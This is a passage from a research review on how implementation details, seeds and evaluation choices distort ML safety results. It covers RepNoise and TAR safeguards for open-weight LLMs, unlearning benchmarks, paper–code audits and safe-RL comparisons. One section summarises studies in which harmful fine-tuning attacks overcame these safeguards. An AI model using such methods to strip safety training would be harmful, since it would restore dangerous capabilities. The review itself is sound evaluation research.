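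*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark's default limit of 8/255 permits changes so large that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of real-world security, which Croce and colleagues also warn against. It matters less when comparing classifiers, since they all face the same attack.

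### Safeguards for open-weight language models

Anyone can download an open-weight language model and train it further, which may weaken its safety training. Some researchers have therefore developed safeguards meant to withstand this. RepNoise aims to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions, and TAR aims to keep a model from regaining knowledge about weapons. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to prove robust under the paper's evaluation.

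*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested both safeguards using the developers' saved models. It used only kinds of attack that the original papers had considered, but varied details of the evaluation. Because the models stayed the same, differences in the results came from the tests.

Random variation between runs was enough to change whether a defence appeared to work. The original RepNoise evaluation used the training data in a fixed order and had no other source of randomness, so repeating it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each test with five seeds. The published results fell within the range they observed, so the original report was accurate, but in some settings the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one without the safeguard. TAR's results varied in a similar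 way. If a safeguard fails in 20 percent of runs, a single run has an 80 percent chance of missing the failure, and five runs still have about a 33 percent chance of missing it.

The training program mattered too. When Qi's group repeated the tests with their own program, using the same saved models, data and stated settings, the safeguards looked less durable. The defence itself had not changed, so this is drift in the evaluation, similar to the differences between libraries for preference training.

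Averaging test results can also hide failures. TAR's developers ran 28 tests and reported the average in their main table, although 20 of the tests were variations on the same procedure and data. Suppose a model scores 25 percent, the level of random guessing, on weapons-related questions after 26 tests and 60 percent after the other two. The average is 27.5 percent, which makes the safeguard look successful. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst result is a better measure of security. Both original papers disclosed some conditions under which their safeguards failed, but Qi and colleagues note that TAR's developers didn't emphasize this in their security claims.

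### A corrected version of TAR

In another test of TAR, the defence itself was at fault. Its first public version scored about 25 percent on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons in a plain question format. When Qi's group put the same questions in a chat format and had GPT-4o and human graders read the full responses, the score rose above 45 percent, so the model had kept more of the knowledge than the original test suggested.

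TAR's developers then independently released a second version. They explained that the data used to preserve the model's general abilities had accidentally included many biology-related texts, so the training had protected some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. This was an implementation error that a narrow evaluation had missed.

In Qi's re-test, correcting the training data stopped the second version from scoring higher in the chat format, but its results still varied greatly between seeds.

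The correction also had drawbacks. Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 harmless biology questions and used another language model to score how unnatural the answers were. The score was 3.8 for the unprotected model, 5.0 for the first version of TAR and 16.4 for the second, whose answers were often nonsense. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74.4 percent without TAR to 4.8 percent with the second version. The second version also complied more often with harmful requests in general, at a rate of 18.8 percent on one test compared with 4.3 percent for the unprotected model.

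Qi's group contacted the developers of both safeguards to confirm that it had re-implemented their methods correctly, and it used the second version of TAR for most of its results at the developers' request. This makes a simple mistake by the re-testers less likely. The group still concludes that neither safeguard is durable in its current form, though it says that such methods may make attacks harder and could improve.

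*TamperTest* (2026) introduces a common framework that measures safety and general ability throughout further training, not only before and after it, and reports failures in existing defences. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that tamper resistance should mean more than resistance to harmful training.

### Unlearning methods in one codebase

TAR is one of a wider group of unlearning methods, which remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brought nine unlearning algorithms and three benchmarks into one codebase. The benchmarks include TOFU, which tests whether a model has forgotten facts about 200 invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news articles and books.

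At least one method in the older code differed from its paper. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) trains a model to treat the text it should forget as a bad answer. Dorna and colleagues point out that the TOFU and MUSE code used different formulas for it. The MUSE version departs from the NPO paper, and the difference carried over into the code for SimNPO, a later variant. NPO results on the two benchmarks therefore come from two different algorithms. OpenUnlearning uses the paper's formula for both benchmarks.

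TOFU and MUSE now direct users to OpenUnlearning for their maintained code, so it has become the reference implementation for both benchmarks. Sharing one codebase prevents such mismatches, but any mistake in it would affect every comparison.

Dorna and colleagues also gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each and compared them on TOFU. They scored how much each model had forgotten, how well it protected privacy and how useful it remained, then combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. SimNPO came first with 0.53, RMU came second with 0.52, and NPO scored only 0.15 because its privacy score was 0.06. GradDiff, a simpler method, came last with 0.009, but an ordinary average of the three scores would put it second. They acknowledge that the ranking depends on the scoring scheme. They also tuned only for forgetting and usefulness, because the privacy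 tests require a model that was never trained on the data, and developers usually don't have one. Some of the low privacy scores may therefore reflect the tuning more than the methods.

The new codebase changes the evaluation as well. TOFU's Truth Ratio compares the probability $p$ that a model gives to a correct answer with the probability $q$ that it gives to a similar wrong one. The original and new formulas are

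$$\text{original: } \min\!\left(\frac{p}{q},\, \frac{q}{p}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{OpenUnlearning: } \frac{p}{p+q}$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.2, the original formula gives 0.25 and the new one gives 0.8. If the probabilities are swapped, the original still gives 0.25, but the new one gives 0.2. The new formula is better at detecting knowledge because it distinguishes a model that assigns a higher probability to the right answer from one that assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer. Dorna and colleagues disclose the change, but anyone who compares a new Truth Ratio with one from an older paper could easily miss it.

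Dorna's group trained 30 models on the facts in question and 30 without them to find out which measures to trust. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the correct answer, scored the model trained on the facts higher in 79 percent of pairs, and the new Truth Ratio did so in 95 percent.

Another check tested whether the scores stayed stable when the models' weights were stored less precisely, which shouldn't restore any knowledge. Several privacy tests distinguished the two groups of models well but did badly on this check. The printed formula for the check seems to have its before and after labels swapped. As written, it gives the maximum score when the measured knowledge rises, which is the failure it is meant to detect. The published scores are probably sound, since the intended formula is clear from the text, but anyone implementing the check from the paper could get it backwards.

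All of these measures are based on a model's outputs. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) compares models' internal representations before and after unlearning, and finds that some algorithms with good output scores leave the representations very similar to the original model's.

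## Audits of papers against their code

The mismatches so far were found because someone studied a particular program closely, so they don't show how common mismatches are. To find out, researchers would have to choose papers at random, compare each with its code, and have people confirm every mismatch. No published audit seems to do all three. The largest collection of confirmed mismatches contains only problems that someone reported, while the best random sample relies on mismatches that language models found and no person has verified.

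### Mismatches that people reported

Baumgärtner and Gurevych built the collection, SciCoQA, from two sources. The first was 10,636 issues, the public messages in which users report problems to developers, from 1,890 GitHub repositories that mention a research paper. A small language model picked out 232 issues that seemed to describe a mismatch between paper and code, and the researchers confirmed 59 by hand. The second source was 171 reproducibility papers, each reporting an attempt to reproduce one published study. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible mismatches from these, and the researchers confirmed 65 by hand.

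Two language models then compared each of the 124 reports with the original paper and code, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This left 92 mismatches in 72 papers. The table sorts them by type, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Type | From GitHub issues | From reproducibility papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 30 | 21 | 51 (55%) |
| Paper omission | 4 | 25 | 29 (32%) |
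| Code omission | 8 | 4 | 12 (13%) |
| All | 42 | 50 | 92 |

Most mismatches affect the core of a method. Algorithms account for 25 percent and loss functions for 24 percent, and the rest involve model architecture, data, training and evaluation. One paper describes a penalty on negative values of a quantity, but its code penalizes positive values.

The types of mismatch reported depend on who was looking. Paper omissions make up half of the mismatches from reproducibility papers but only a tenth of those from GitHub issues. This is probably because people who fail to reproduce a result have to search for what the paper left out, while ordinary users mostly notice when the code contradicts something they have read.

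Like Hundal and colleagues' 23 papers, SciCoQA shows that a problem exists but not how common it is. Dividing its 59 confirmed issues by its 1,890 repositories gives about 3 percent, though perhaps nobody ever compared the code with the paper for many of those repositories.

Another check by Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggests that human reports miss many mismatches. They took 20 papers from the dataset, had three language models search for further mismatches, and verified the findings by hand. Including the mismatches already on record, there were 129, or more than six per paper, compared with 1.3 per paper across SciCoQA. Each model found at least 19 valid mismatches that the other two missed, so a fourth model would probably have found more. But these papers aren't typical, because someone had already reported a mismatch in each.

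SciCoQA leaves out bugs and adjustable defaults, so it would exclude the cost-limit bug in FSRL's CPO and TRL's default KL penalty of zero. It would probably also exclude the difference between the two versions of Adam, because that difference is in PyTorch and TensorFlow rather than in a paper's accompanying code.

### Earlier surveys of reproducibility

Older surveys examined whether other people could obtain a paper's results, rather than whether its code matched the paper. The ML Reproducibility Challenge, one of SciCoQA's sources, invites volunteers to test published machine-learning papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants signed up to test 173 papers from NeurIPS 2019, about 12 percent of those accepted, and that reviewers assessed 84 reports. Participants chose which papers to test, and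 many were students doing a course project. The organizers gave no overall reproducibility score because they thought most reports were too nuanced for one.

Mismatches may survive peer review partly because reviewers often don't look at the code. At the same conference, reviewers said that code was available in 5,298 cases and that they had looked at it in 2,255 of them, or 43 percent. Far fewer probably compared it with the paper in detail.

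In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5 percent), where success usually meant confirming at least three quarters of a paper's claims. This should be a good way to detect omissions, because someone working only from a paper should fail to reproduce a result that depends on a trick found only in the code.

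Raff recalls missing steps, missing settings and seemingly minor details as among the main reasons for failure, but didn't record the cause in each case. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors answered questions and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. This may be because authors knew important details they hadn't published, although those with sound papers may also be more willing to reply.

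The 93 failures may not all be due to omissions in the papers, since one person did all the work, wasn't an expert in every topic, and never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster. A successful reproduction also doesn't establish that a paper matches its code, because the paper's main claims can hold even if the code does something different.

### Audits of whole samples

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often papers differ from their code. The researchers started with 742 spotlight papers from the ICML 2026 conference and found 241 with code and experiments. They drew 50 of these at random and kept the 36 that they had the materials and computing power to test. Language-model agents then compared each paper's description of its main experiments with the code.

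The agents recorded 238 contradictions, or 6.6 per paper. They rated 73 as highly severe, and 25 of the 36 papers had at least one of these. The contradictions include 41 in hyperparameters, 41 in the training objective and 40 in the data. One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001 where the code uses 0.001, and another describes a distance where the code uses the squared distance. SciCoQA's rules would exclude some of the hyperparameter contradictions, but removing all 41 still leaves 5.5 per paper.

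No person verified these findings, and the agents also assigned the severity ratings. Even if a third of the reported contradictions were mistaken, more than four per paper would remain. Their effect on results is much less certain. In another part of the project, five people independently tried to reproduce 1,463 published numbers from the same papers, following the text wherever it conflicted with the code. About 70 percent of the numbers were compatible with theirs. Many of the contradictions may therefore make little difference, but testing this would require running each experiment once as the paper describes it and once as the code implements it.

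An audit with human review produced a much lower count. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) checked 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference, covering 133 figures and tables. An agent examined and ran the code, and people decided which problems to raise with the authors. They raised 20 in ten papers, including missing code, programs that failed to run, and conflicts between paper and code.

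That is 28 percent of papers, compared with the 69 percent in which Wang's agents found a severe contradiction. The audits used different standards, which probably explains much of the gap. Dong and colleagues let authors declare in advance what their code could not reproduce, and raised only problems they could reasonably ask authors to fix. Their audit also shows that matching numbers aren't enough, since three of the 48 figures and tables that passed the agent's check still needed clarification or repair.

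A larger effort, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, asked coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper at the conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants examined 2,226 papers, and that automated judging found at least one false or contested claim in 23 percent of them. This figure doesn't measure how often code differs from its paper, because a claim can fail even when the two match exactly. Some of the reproductions were also unreliable. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and Dong and colleagues describe a case in which the organizers withdrew a finding because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

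### No audit of safety papers

No audit seems to compare AI safety papers as a group with their code. The closest large study, by Olszewski and colleagues, concerns AI in cybersecurity. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), they spent more than eight person-years checking nearly 750 papers from 2013 to 2022 by hand. They assessed whether others could reproduce the computations, not whether the code matched the text.

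*Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) examines safety research, but only one leaderboard, which ranks AI models that control robots. It scores the same recorded behaviour with different versions of the scoring program to test how a revision affects the results. The errors in OmniSafe and FSRL also show that drift occurs in safety code, but not whether it is more or less common there than in other machine-learning code.

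### How well language models find mismatches

Auditing hundreds of safety papers would be fairly cheap if language models could reliably find mismatches between papers and their code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 models on this task. Each prompt contained a paper and its code and asked for a list of mismatches, and another model judged whether the list included the known ones. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7 percent).

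The better models reported few false mismatches. When the researchers checked findings that weren't in the dataset, 94 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86 percent of GPT-5's were valid. A mismatch reported by such a model is therefore worth investigating, but if the model reports none, that is weak evidence that the code follows the paper.

To make the test larger, the researchers also had GPT-5 create 543 artificial mismatches by editing the code of other papers. The table shows the percentage of all mismatches, real and artificial, that three of the best models found. GPT-5's results may be too high because it created the artificial ones.

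| Model | Code omissions | Differences | Paper omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 70.1 | 63.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.7 | 56.4 | 41.9 |

Mismatches were harder to find in large codebases. GPT-5 found 78 percent of them when all of the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but 51 percent when some of it came after the first 131,000.

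The models may also have found some mismatches by drawing on papers they were trained on. Without the paper, the eight best models still found an average of 21 percent of the real mismatches, compared with 40 percent when they had it. They could get some information from summaries in the repositories, but many of the papers were probably also in their training data. Most models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely too recent to have been included.

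### Why paper omissions are hardest to find

A model can search the code for each step that the paper describes and report any that are missing or implemented differently. Important details that the paper omits are harder to find, because a repository contains thousands of details that no paper needs to mention, and the model has to work out which ones matter.

Omissions are hard to detect, as PPO shows. A model that checks OpenAI's code against the PPO paper step by step will find the clipped objective just as the paper describes it. The paper gives the model no reason to look for reward scaling, and if the model came across the relevant lines, it could easily classify them as routine engineering. Yet reward scaling significantly affected Engstrom and colleagues' results. Omissions are therefore the most important type of discrepancy for anyone who wants to know whether a new algorithm's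 advantage comes from an unreported tweak.

Even experts can't always tell which details are trivial. Baumgärtner and Gurevych give a small number added to a denominator for numerical stability as an example of a detail too minor to count. But in Huang and colleagues' work on preference training, the way Adam handles such a number changed the early KL divergence by a factor of six. Often the only way to find out whether a detail matters is to run an ablation.

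Audits that start from the paper will undercount omissions from it. Wang and colleagues counted 238 contradictions, all of them with explicit statements in a paper. Their agents recorded only 11 cases in which the paper omitted a detail, and the researchers left these out of the total. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* has the same limitation. Its method takes a sentence from a paper and looks for the code that implements it, so it misses code that no sentence describes.

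### Searching in both directions

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to compare a paper with its code. One agent lists claims from the paper, and another looks for each claim in the code. Then one agent lists important features of the code, and another looks for each feature in the paper. The system reports any feature missing from the paper as a paper omission.

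Both searches can produce false alarms. If a paper says only that training uses randomly altered images, an agent might assume this means cropping and report a mismatch when the code flips the images instead. Dude therefore has a negotiation step, in which one agent rereads the paper and states the claim more precisely before another checks the code again. Dude also filters out code features that have little to do with the paper's subject, to avoid reporting trivial ones. For example, code that stores numbers less precisely matters in a paper about shrinking models, but usually not in one about a new architecture.

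The table shows results on SciCoQA's 92 real mismatches with GPT-5.4, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| System | Known mismatches found | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 54 | 5 | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents, simple version | 69 | 24 | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude without negotiation | 69 | 10 | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| Dude without filtering | 75 | 26 | 81.5% | 74.3% |
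| Dude | 74 | 5 | 80.4% | 93.7% |

With DeepSeek V4, Dude raised recall, the share of known mismatches that a system found, from 52.2 to 75.0 percent. Across four language models, the average gain was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points, as expected from a search that also starts from the code. Filtering removed 21 false reports and one real mismatch. Precision here ignores valid findings that aren't in SciCoQA.

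The rise from 46.7 percent in the original study to 80.4 percent probably overstates the progress. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, while Baumgärtner and Gurevych used a smaller model. Dude's agents could also find some of SciCoQA's answers online, because the answers come from public GitHub issues and published reports, and the agents can search the web for work that a paper cites. The comparison with a single GPT-5.4 model is more informative, because the same model judged both systems.

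A test on 20 papers from ICML 2025 and ICLR 2026 partly avoids the problem of published answers. Dude reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, while a single model reported 29 valid and 3 invalid. The simple multi-agent version reported 46 valid mismatches but 21 invalid ones. Nobody knows how many mismatches these papers contain, so the test gives little indication of how many Dude missed.

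### Newer models

Language models have improved since these tests, so current models may well do better than either study suggests. Liu and colleagues did not run the full comparison with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 because of the cost, and nobody seems to have published SciCoQA results for later models.

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used GitHub issues from 1,149 machine-learning papers to test whether agents can find obstacles to reproducing results. oracore.dev reports that the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one problem related to a human report for about 90 percent of the papers. This is an easier standard than SciCoQA's, because an agent that finds only one of five reported problems in a paper still succeeds on that paper.

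Wang and colleagues tested whether newer models could detect invalid reproductions by other agents, such as those in which an agent had copied a published number instead of measuring it. Of 818 results that two people had checked, 39 were invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol found 31 of these and Claude Opus 5 found 24, and each wrongly flagged four valid results. This task differs from comparing a paper with its code, but here too the models produced few false positives and missed a substantial share of the problems.

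## What drift means for claims that one safety method beats another

A researcher who reports that one safety method beats another has compared two programs. Part of the gap between their scores comes from the methods, part from how people programmed them, and part from chance. The claim holds for the methods only if they account for much more of the gap than programming and chance do.

### The parts of a score

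Suppose a researcher runs algorithm $k$ in implementation $i$ with seed $s$. The measured score is a sum:

$$Y_{k,i,s} = m + M_k + L_i + X_{k,i} + e_{k,i,s}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average. The algorithm effect $M_k$ is what algorithm $k$ adds on average across implementations. The implementation effect $L_i$ is what library $i$ adds to every algorithm in it, for example through better network initialization. The interaction $X_{k,i}$ measures how well library $i$ suits algorithm $k$ in particular, and $e_{k,i,s}$ is seed noise.

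Now suppose a paper compares algorithm 1 from library P with algorithm 2 from library Q, and averages each over several seeds. The gap is

$$\bar Y_{1,P} - \bar Y_{2,Q} = (M_1 - M_2) + (L_P - L_Q) + (X_{1,P} - X_{2,Q}) + (\bar e_{1,P} - \bar e_{2,Q})$$

The experiment measures only the total gap in scores, which combines the unknown effects of the algorithms and their libraries. If algorithm 1 leads by 10 points, it may be 10 points better, or it may be 5 points worse but implemented in a library that adds 15. No statistical method can distinguish these cases using only the scores.

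Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two programs, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from variation between implementations of the same algorithm. Suppose normalized cost has a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds and 0.2 between implementations of one algorithm. With one implementation of each algorithm, the standard error of the difference between algorithms is 0.37 for 3 seeds and 0.29 for 100, and no number of seeds can bring it below 0.28. Three implementations of each algorithm with 3 seeds each bring it down to 0.22 with only nine runs per algorithm. This last figure assumes that the implementations are independent, but many are partial copies of one another.

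### Two Lagrangian methods on PointGoal1

Ji and colleagues' comparison of SafePO with older code contains a small example. For the navigation task PointGoal1, the table shows normalized cost, where a value above 1 breaks the limit, and reward as a fraction of PPO's. Safety Starter Agents is OpenAI's code.

| Algorithm | SafePO: cost | SafePO: reward | OpenAI's code: cost | OpenAI's code: reward |
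|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.50 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Someone who used SafePO would recommend TRPO-Lagrangian, since PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the cost limit by half and earns less reward. In OpenAI's code, both methods meet the limit and earn about the same reward, and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost. CPO's cost is 1.10 in SafePO and 1.99 in OpenAI's code, so PPO-Lagrangian has the highest cost of the three methods in SafePO and the lowest in OpenAI's code.

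The four costs average 1.03. PPO-Lagrangian averages 0.105 above that and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.105 below. SafePO averages 0.175 above and OpenAI's code 0.175 below. That leaves an interaction of 0.19, so the cost of PPO-Lagrangian in SafePO breaks down as

$$1.50 = 1.03 + \underbrace{0.105}_{\text{algorithm}} + \underbrace{0.175}_{\text{implementation}} + \underbrace{0.19}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The algorithm effect is the smallest of the three. A comparison of SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian with OpenAI's TRPO-Lagrangian would show PPO-Lagrangian to be worse by 0.56, while one with the libraries swapped would show it to be better by 0.14.

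However, these estimates also contain seed noise. In the OmniSafe study by Ji and colleagues, TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 22.98 unsafe steps on the same task, with a standard deviation of 8.45, and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 25.80, with a standard deviation of 34.99. If PPO-Lagrangian varied as much in the other two libraries, and each of their averages came from ten independent evaluations, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 16 unsafe steps. The actual difference is about 18, so chance could explain much of it. Published numbers can support opposite recommendations, but this example doesn't prove that the code is responsible. Testing that would take more seeds in all four programs.

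### What better statistics can settle

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) wrote the standard reference on seed noise, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly sampled small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. The median score across games was so unstable that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs to estimate it reliably.

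As a remedy that takes less compute, Agarwal and colleagues recommend resampled confidence intervals, which Hundal and colleagues later used to compare libraries. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It varies less than the median and is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean.

These tools measure uncertainty about a program. The 100 runs of each algorithm came from a single implementation, so the intervals cover the sum $M_k + L_i + X_{k,i}$, not the algorithm effect alone. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly limit their scope to whether new runs would give similar results, and leave missing information about the experiments to other work.

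In their own study, they found that an algorithm called DER may be better than one called OTR, contrary to the published scores, and they attributed the discrepancy to too few runs. But neither algorithm had public code for this benchmark, so they reimplemented both in the Dopamine library. They also changed DER to use 10 steps of observed reward in each value estimate instead of 20. The new code may have contributed to the reversal. In another comparison, they used Dopamine's version of Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN. They noted that this version lacks three of the original components, a difference that an interval around its score doesn't show.

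The interquartile mean is also a poor summary of cost. Suppose six of eight runs have a cost of 5 and the other two have 100. The interquartile mean is 5, well within a limit of 25, but the ordinary mean is 28.75. Dropping extreme runs makes sense for comparing typical reward, but those runs may matter most in a safety test.

Standard deviations can hide failures too. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that about 30 percent of PPO runs failed on a task in which the agent swings up a pendulum, and that these runs fell outside the range of one standard deviation around the average. In that paper, Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs. They studied reward. The 95th percentile of cost would likewise show how bad the worst runs get, but only for the one program tested.

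### Why safety claims are more exposed

Safety claims are often about whether a method passes or fails, so a small difference between implementations can reverse the result. Reward claims are usually about the size of a gap, which changes only slightly when one score shifts slightly. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and one implementation of an algorithm has a true cost of 24 while another has 26. With a standard error of 1, the first would pass 84 percent of the time and the second 16 percent. Running more seeds would not resolve the disagreement, because with 16 times as many, the standard error would fall to 0.25, and the first would almost always pass while the second would almost always fail.

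Many algorithms are in this sensitive range by design, because a Lagrange multiplier steers cost towards the limit. In the PointGoal1 runs by Spoor and colleagues, gradient ascent had an average cost of 25.52, almost three standard errors above the limit of 25. The violation is probably real, but it amounts to about half an unsafe step per 1,000-step episode. The best fixed multiplier, at 25.48, and the PID controller also exceeded the limit, so Spoor and colleagues name no best method for this task. At a limit of 26, two of the three would have passed and the fixed multiplier would have ranked first.

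Larger changes in the cost limit have a similar effect. Spoor and colleagues tested two limits and looked for the method with the highest reward among those that met each one. The same method won at both limits only on Walker2d. Some of these wins could be due to chance, but a claim like "PID control beats gradient ascent" still means little without a cost limit.

Pass-or-fail verdicts also affect rankings by reward. Ray and colleagues rank any safe agent above any unsafe one, so an algorithm can drop from first to last if its cost rises from 24.9 to 25.1.

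Averaging over tasks creates a different problem, because low cost on one task can offset a violation on another. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms they tested stayed within the limit on average on the velocity tasks. For SafePO's TRPO-Lagrangian, the six normalized costs, where 1 is the limit, are 0.15, 1.01, 0.71, 2.38, 0.84 and 0.77. Their average of 0.98 is within the limit, although the agent exceeds it by about 1 percent on HalfCheetah and by 138 percent on Humanoid. Averaging only the cost above the limit on each task gives 0.23, while the overall average shows no excess. A re-implementation that fixed Humanoid but slightly raised cost on every other task could exceed the limit on average, even though its worst violation would be much smaller.

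### Which claims survive

A claim about an algorithm still holds when the code changes if the algorithm effect is much larger than the implementation effect and the interaction. The clearest example is the claim that constrained training reduces cost on velocity tasks. For each task, the table below compares ordinary PPO with the worst of the ten constrained programs in Ji and colleagues' comparison.

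| Task | Normalized cost of PPO | Highest cost among the ten programs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 38.33 | 1.09 | 35-fold |
| HalfCheetah | 36.77 | 1.13 | 33-fold |
| Hopper | 22.00 | 1.20 | 18-fold |
| Humanoid | 38.42 | 2.38 | 16-fold |
| Swimmer | 6.61 | 1.67 | 4-fold |
| Walker2d | 36.11 | 1.85 | 20-fold |

Even the worst program cuts cost to a quarter of PPO's or less on every task. The PPO figures come from SafePO alone, but OmniSafe's PPO costs are within 4 percent of them. Drift would have to be very large to overturn this claim. The claim does not cover how useful the trained robots are.

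Even this broad claim has exceptions on navigation tasks, where a constrained program has a higher cost than SafePO's ordinary PPO in 4 of 40 cases. Three are CPO, twice on PointGoal1 and once on CarGoal1, and the fourth is the original FOCOPS code on CarGoal1. All four are in older code and the margins are small, so these programs are probably about as unsafe as PPO.

Some rankings among constrained methods also hold across implementations. CPO has a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian on all four navigation tasks, both in the three implementations that Ji and colleagues compare and in OmniSafe, although one gap in OmniSafe is only 0.32 unsafe steps. The pattern doesn't extend to velocity tasks, where SafePO's CPO has the lower cost on four of six.

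Rankings of methods with similar results are less reliable. The order of TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian by cost reverses between SafePO and OpenAI's code on six of ten tasks, about as often as expected by chance. Some of these reversals don't matter in practice because both costs are below the limit, but the results give no basis for a general claim that either method is safer.

Claims about exact amounts are weaker still, since they depend on every part of the code, including the PPO that serves as the yardstick.

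### Treating the details as part of the algorithm

One response is to stop separating an algorithm from its code, since nobody can run an equation directly. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) makes this point about search methods inspired by natural selection. Standard programs differ from the published pseudocode, and some of the differences are "strictly needed to make an algorithmic idea implementable". If these details are unavoidable and affect the results, it seems artificial to call them contamination. A company that wants a safe robot also has to choose a program, so it needs to know how that program performs.

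This works well for choosing software. If SafePO's TRPO-Lagrangian meets the limit on a company's task and its PPO-Lagrangian doesn't, the company should use the first, whatever the reason. It works less well for research, because researchers want to know what to build on. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, TRPO overtook PPO on Humanoid once it had similar optimizations. They could run that test, and arrive at a better version of TRPO, only because they treated the optimizations as separable from PPO.

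There is also some evidence that an idea and its best-known code differ in quality. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) studies automated research, in which a process tries ideas in code and keeps those that score well. It compares the kept code with fresh implementations of the same ideas. When the process selected code by the mean of five scores, the kept code did better by 0.43 accuracy-equivalent points for one way of writing programs (interval 0.04 to 1.11) and by 0.31 for another (interval −0.09 to 0.77). The differences are small, and the second could be zero. But one would expect selection to produce them, since code that scores well is more likely than average to have been lucky in its details. The same may be true of published algorithms, since researchers presumably released the version that worked.

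Results can also depend on the hardware, even when the code is the same. *Empirical Algorithmics* (2014) compares two search algorithms, MCSa and BBMC, on three computers. BBMC was typically twice as fast on the main computer, but slower more often than not on an older one called Daleview. After a rewrite in C++, MCSa took 29 percent as long on the main computer as on Daleview, while BBMC took 14 percent as long, so no single conversion factor could correct for the hardware. This is an interaction like $X_{k,i}$, with the computer in place of the library. Running time depends on hardware more directly than safety does, but Agarwal and colleagues found little correlation between scores even when they repeated runs with the same code and seeds, because calculations on graphics processors are not fully repeatable.

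People who hold this position should therefore name the library, version, settings and environment in their claims. Others can check a claim about code such as "SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian, with default settings, exceeded a cost limit of 25 on PointGoal1", but they can't check "PPO-Lagrangian is unsafe" because it leaves out these details.

### Running everything in one codebase

Another response is to run every method in the same library. If both algorithms use library P, the implementation effect cancels:

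$$\bar Y_{1,P} - \bar Y_{2,P} = (M_1 - M_2) + (X_{1,P} - X_{2,P}) + (\bar e_{1,P} - \bar e_{2,P})$$

This helps because the methods get the same networks, reward processing and simulator, and a difference in episode length can't be mistaken for a better algorithm. *On the Fair Comparison of Optimization Algorithms in Different Machines* (2023) takes a similar view of running time, arguing that results should be comparable if researchers write both algorithms in the same programming language. It adds that researchers are still responsible for making the implementations fair, which is a problem in any comparison of two algorithms.

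The interaction doesn't cancel, however, and it can decide the result. On PointGoal1, the comparison within SafePO and the comparison within OpenAI's code disagree. The OmniSafe study is a larger test because it ran both TRPO and PPO in three libraries. The table shows TRPO's average reward minus PPO's. Without an interaction, the three numbers in each row would be the same, apart from noise.

| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable Baselines3 |
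|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +66 | −86 | +1,453 |
| HalfCheetah | −194 | −2,044 | +2,110 |
| Hopper | +18 | −488 | +1,628 |
| Humanoid | +355 | +72 | +2,065 |
| Swimmer | −8 | −1 | −15 |
| Walker2d | +294 | −376 | +924 |

PPO scores higher than TRPO on five of six tasks in Tianshou but lower on five of six in Stable Baselines3. Two careful researchers who each used only one of these codebases could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Many of the gaps on individual tasks are smaller than the standard deviations, which often exceed 1,000. Tianshou's average for TRPO on Walker2d also matches its average for another algorithm to two decimals, which may be a copying error. But the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance alone.

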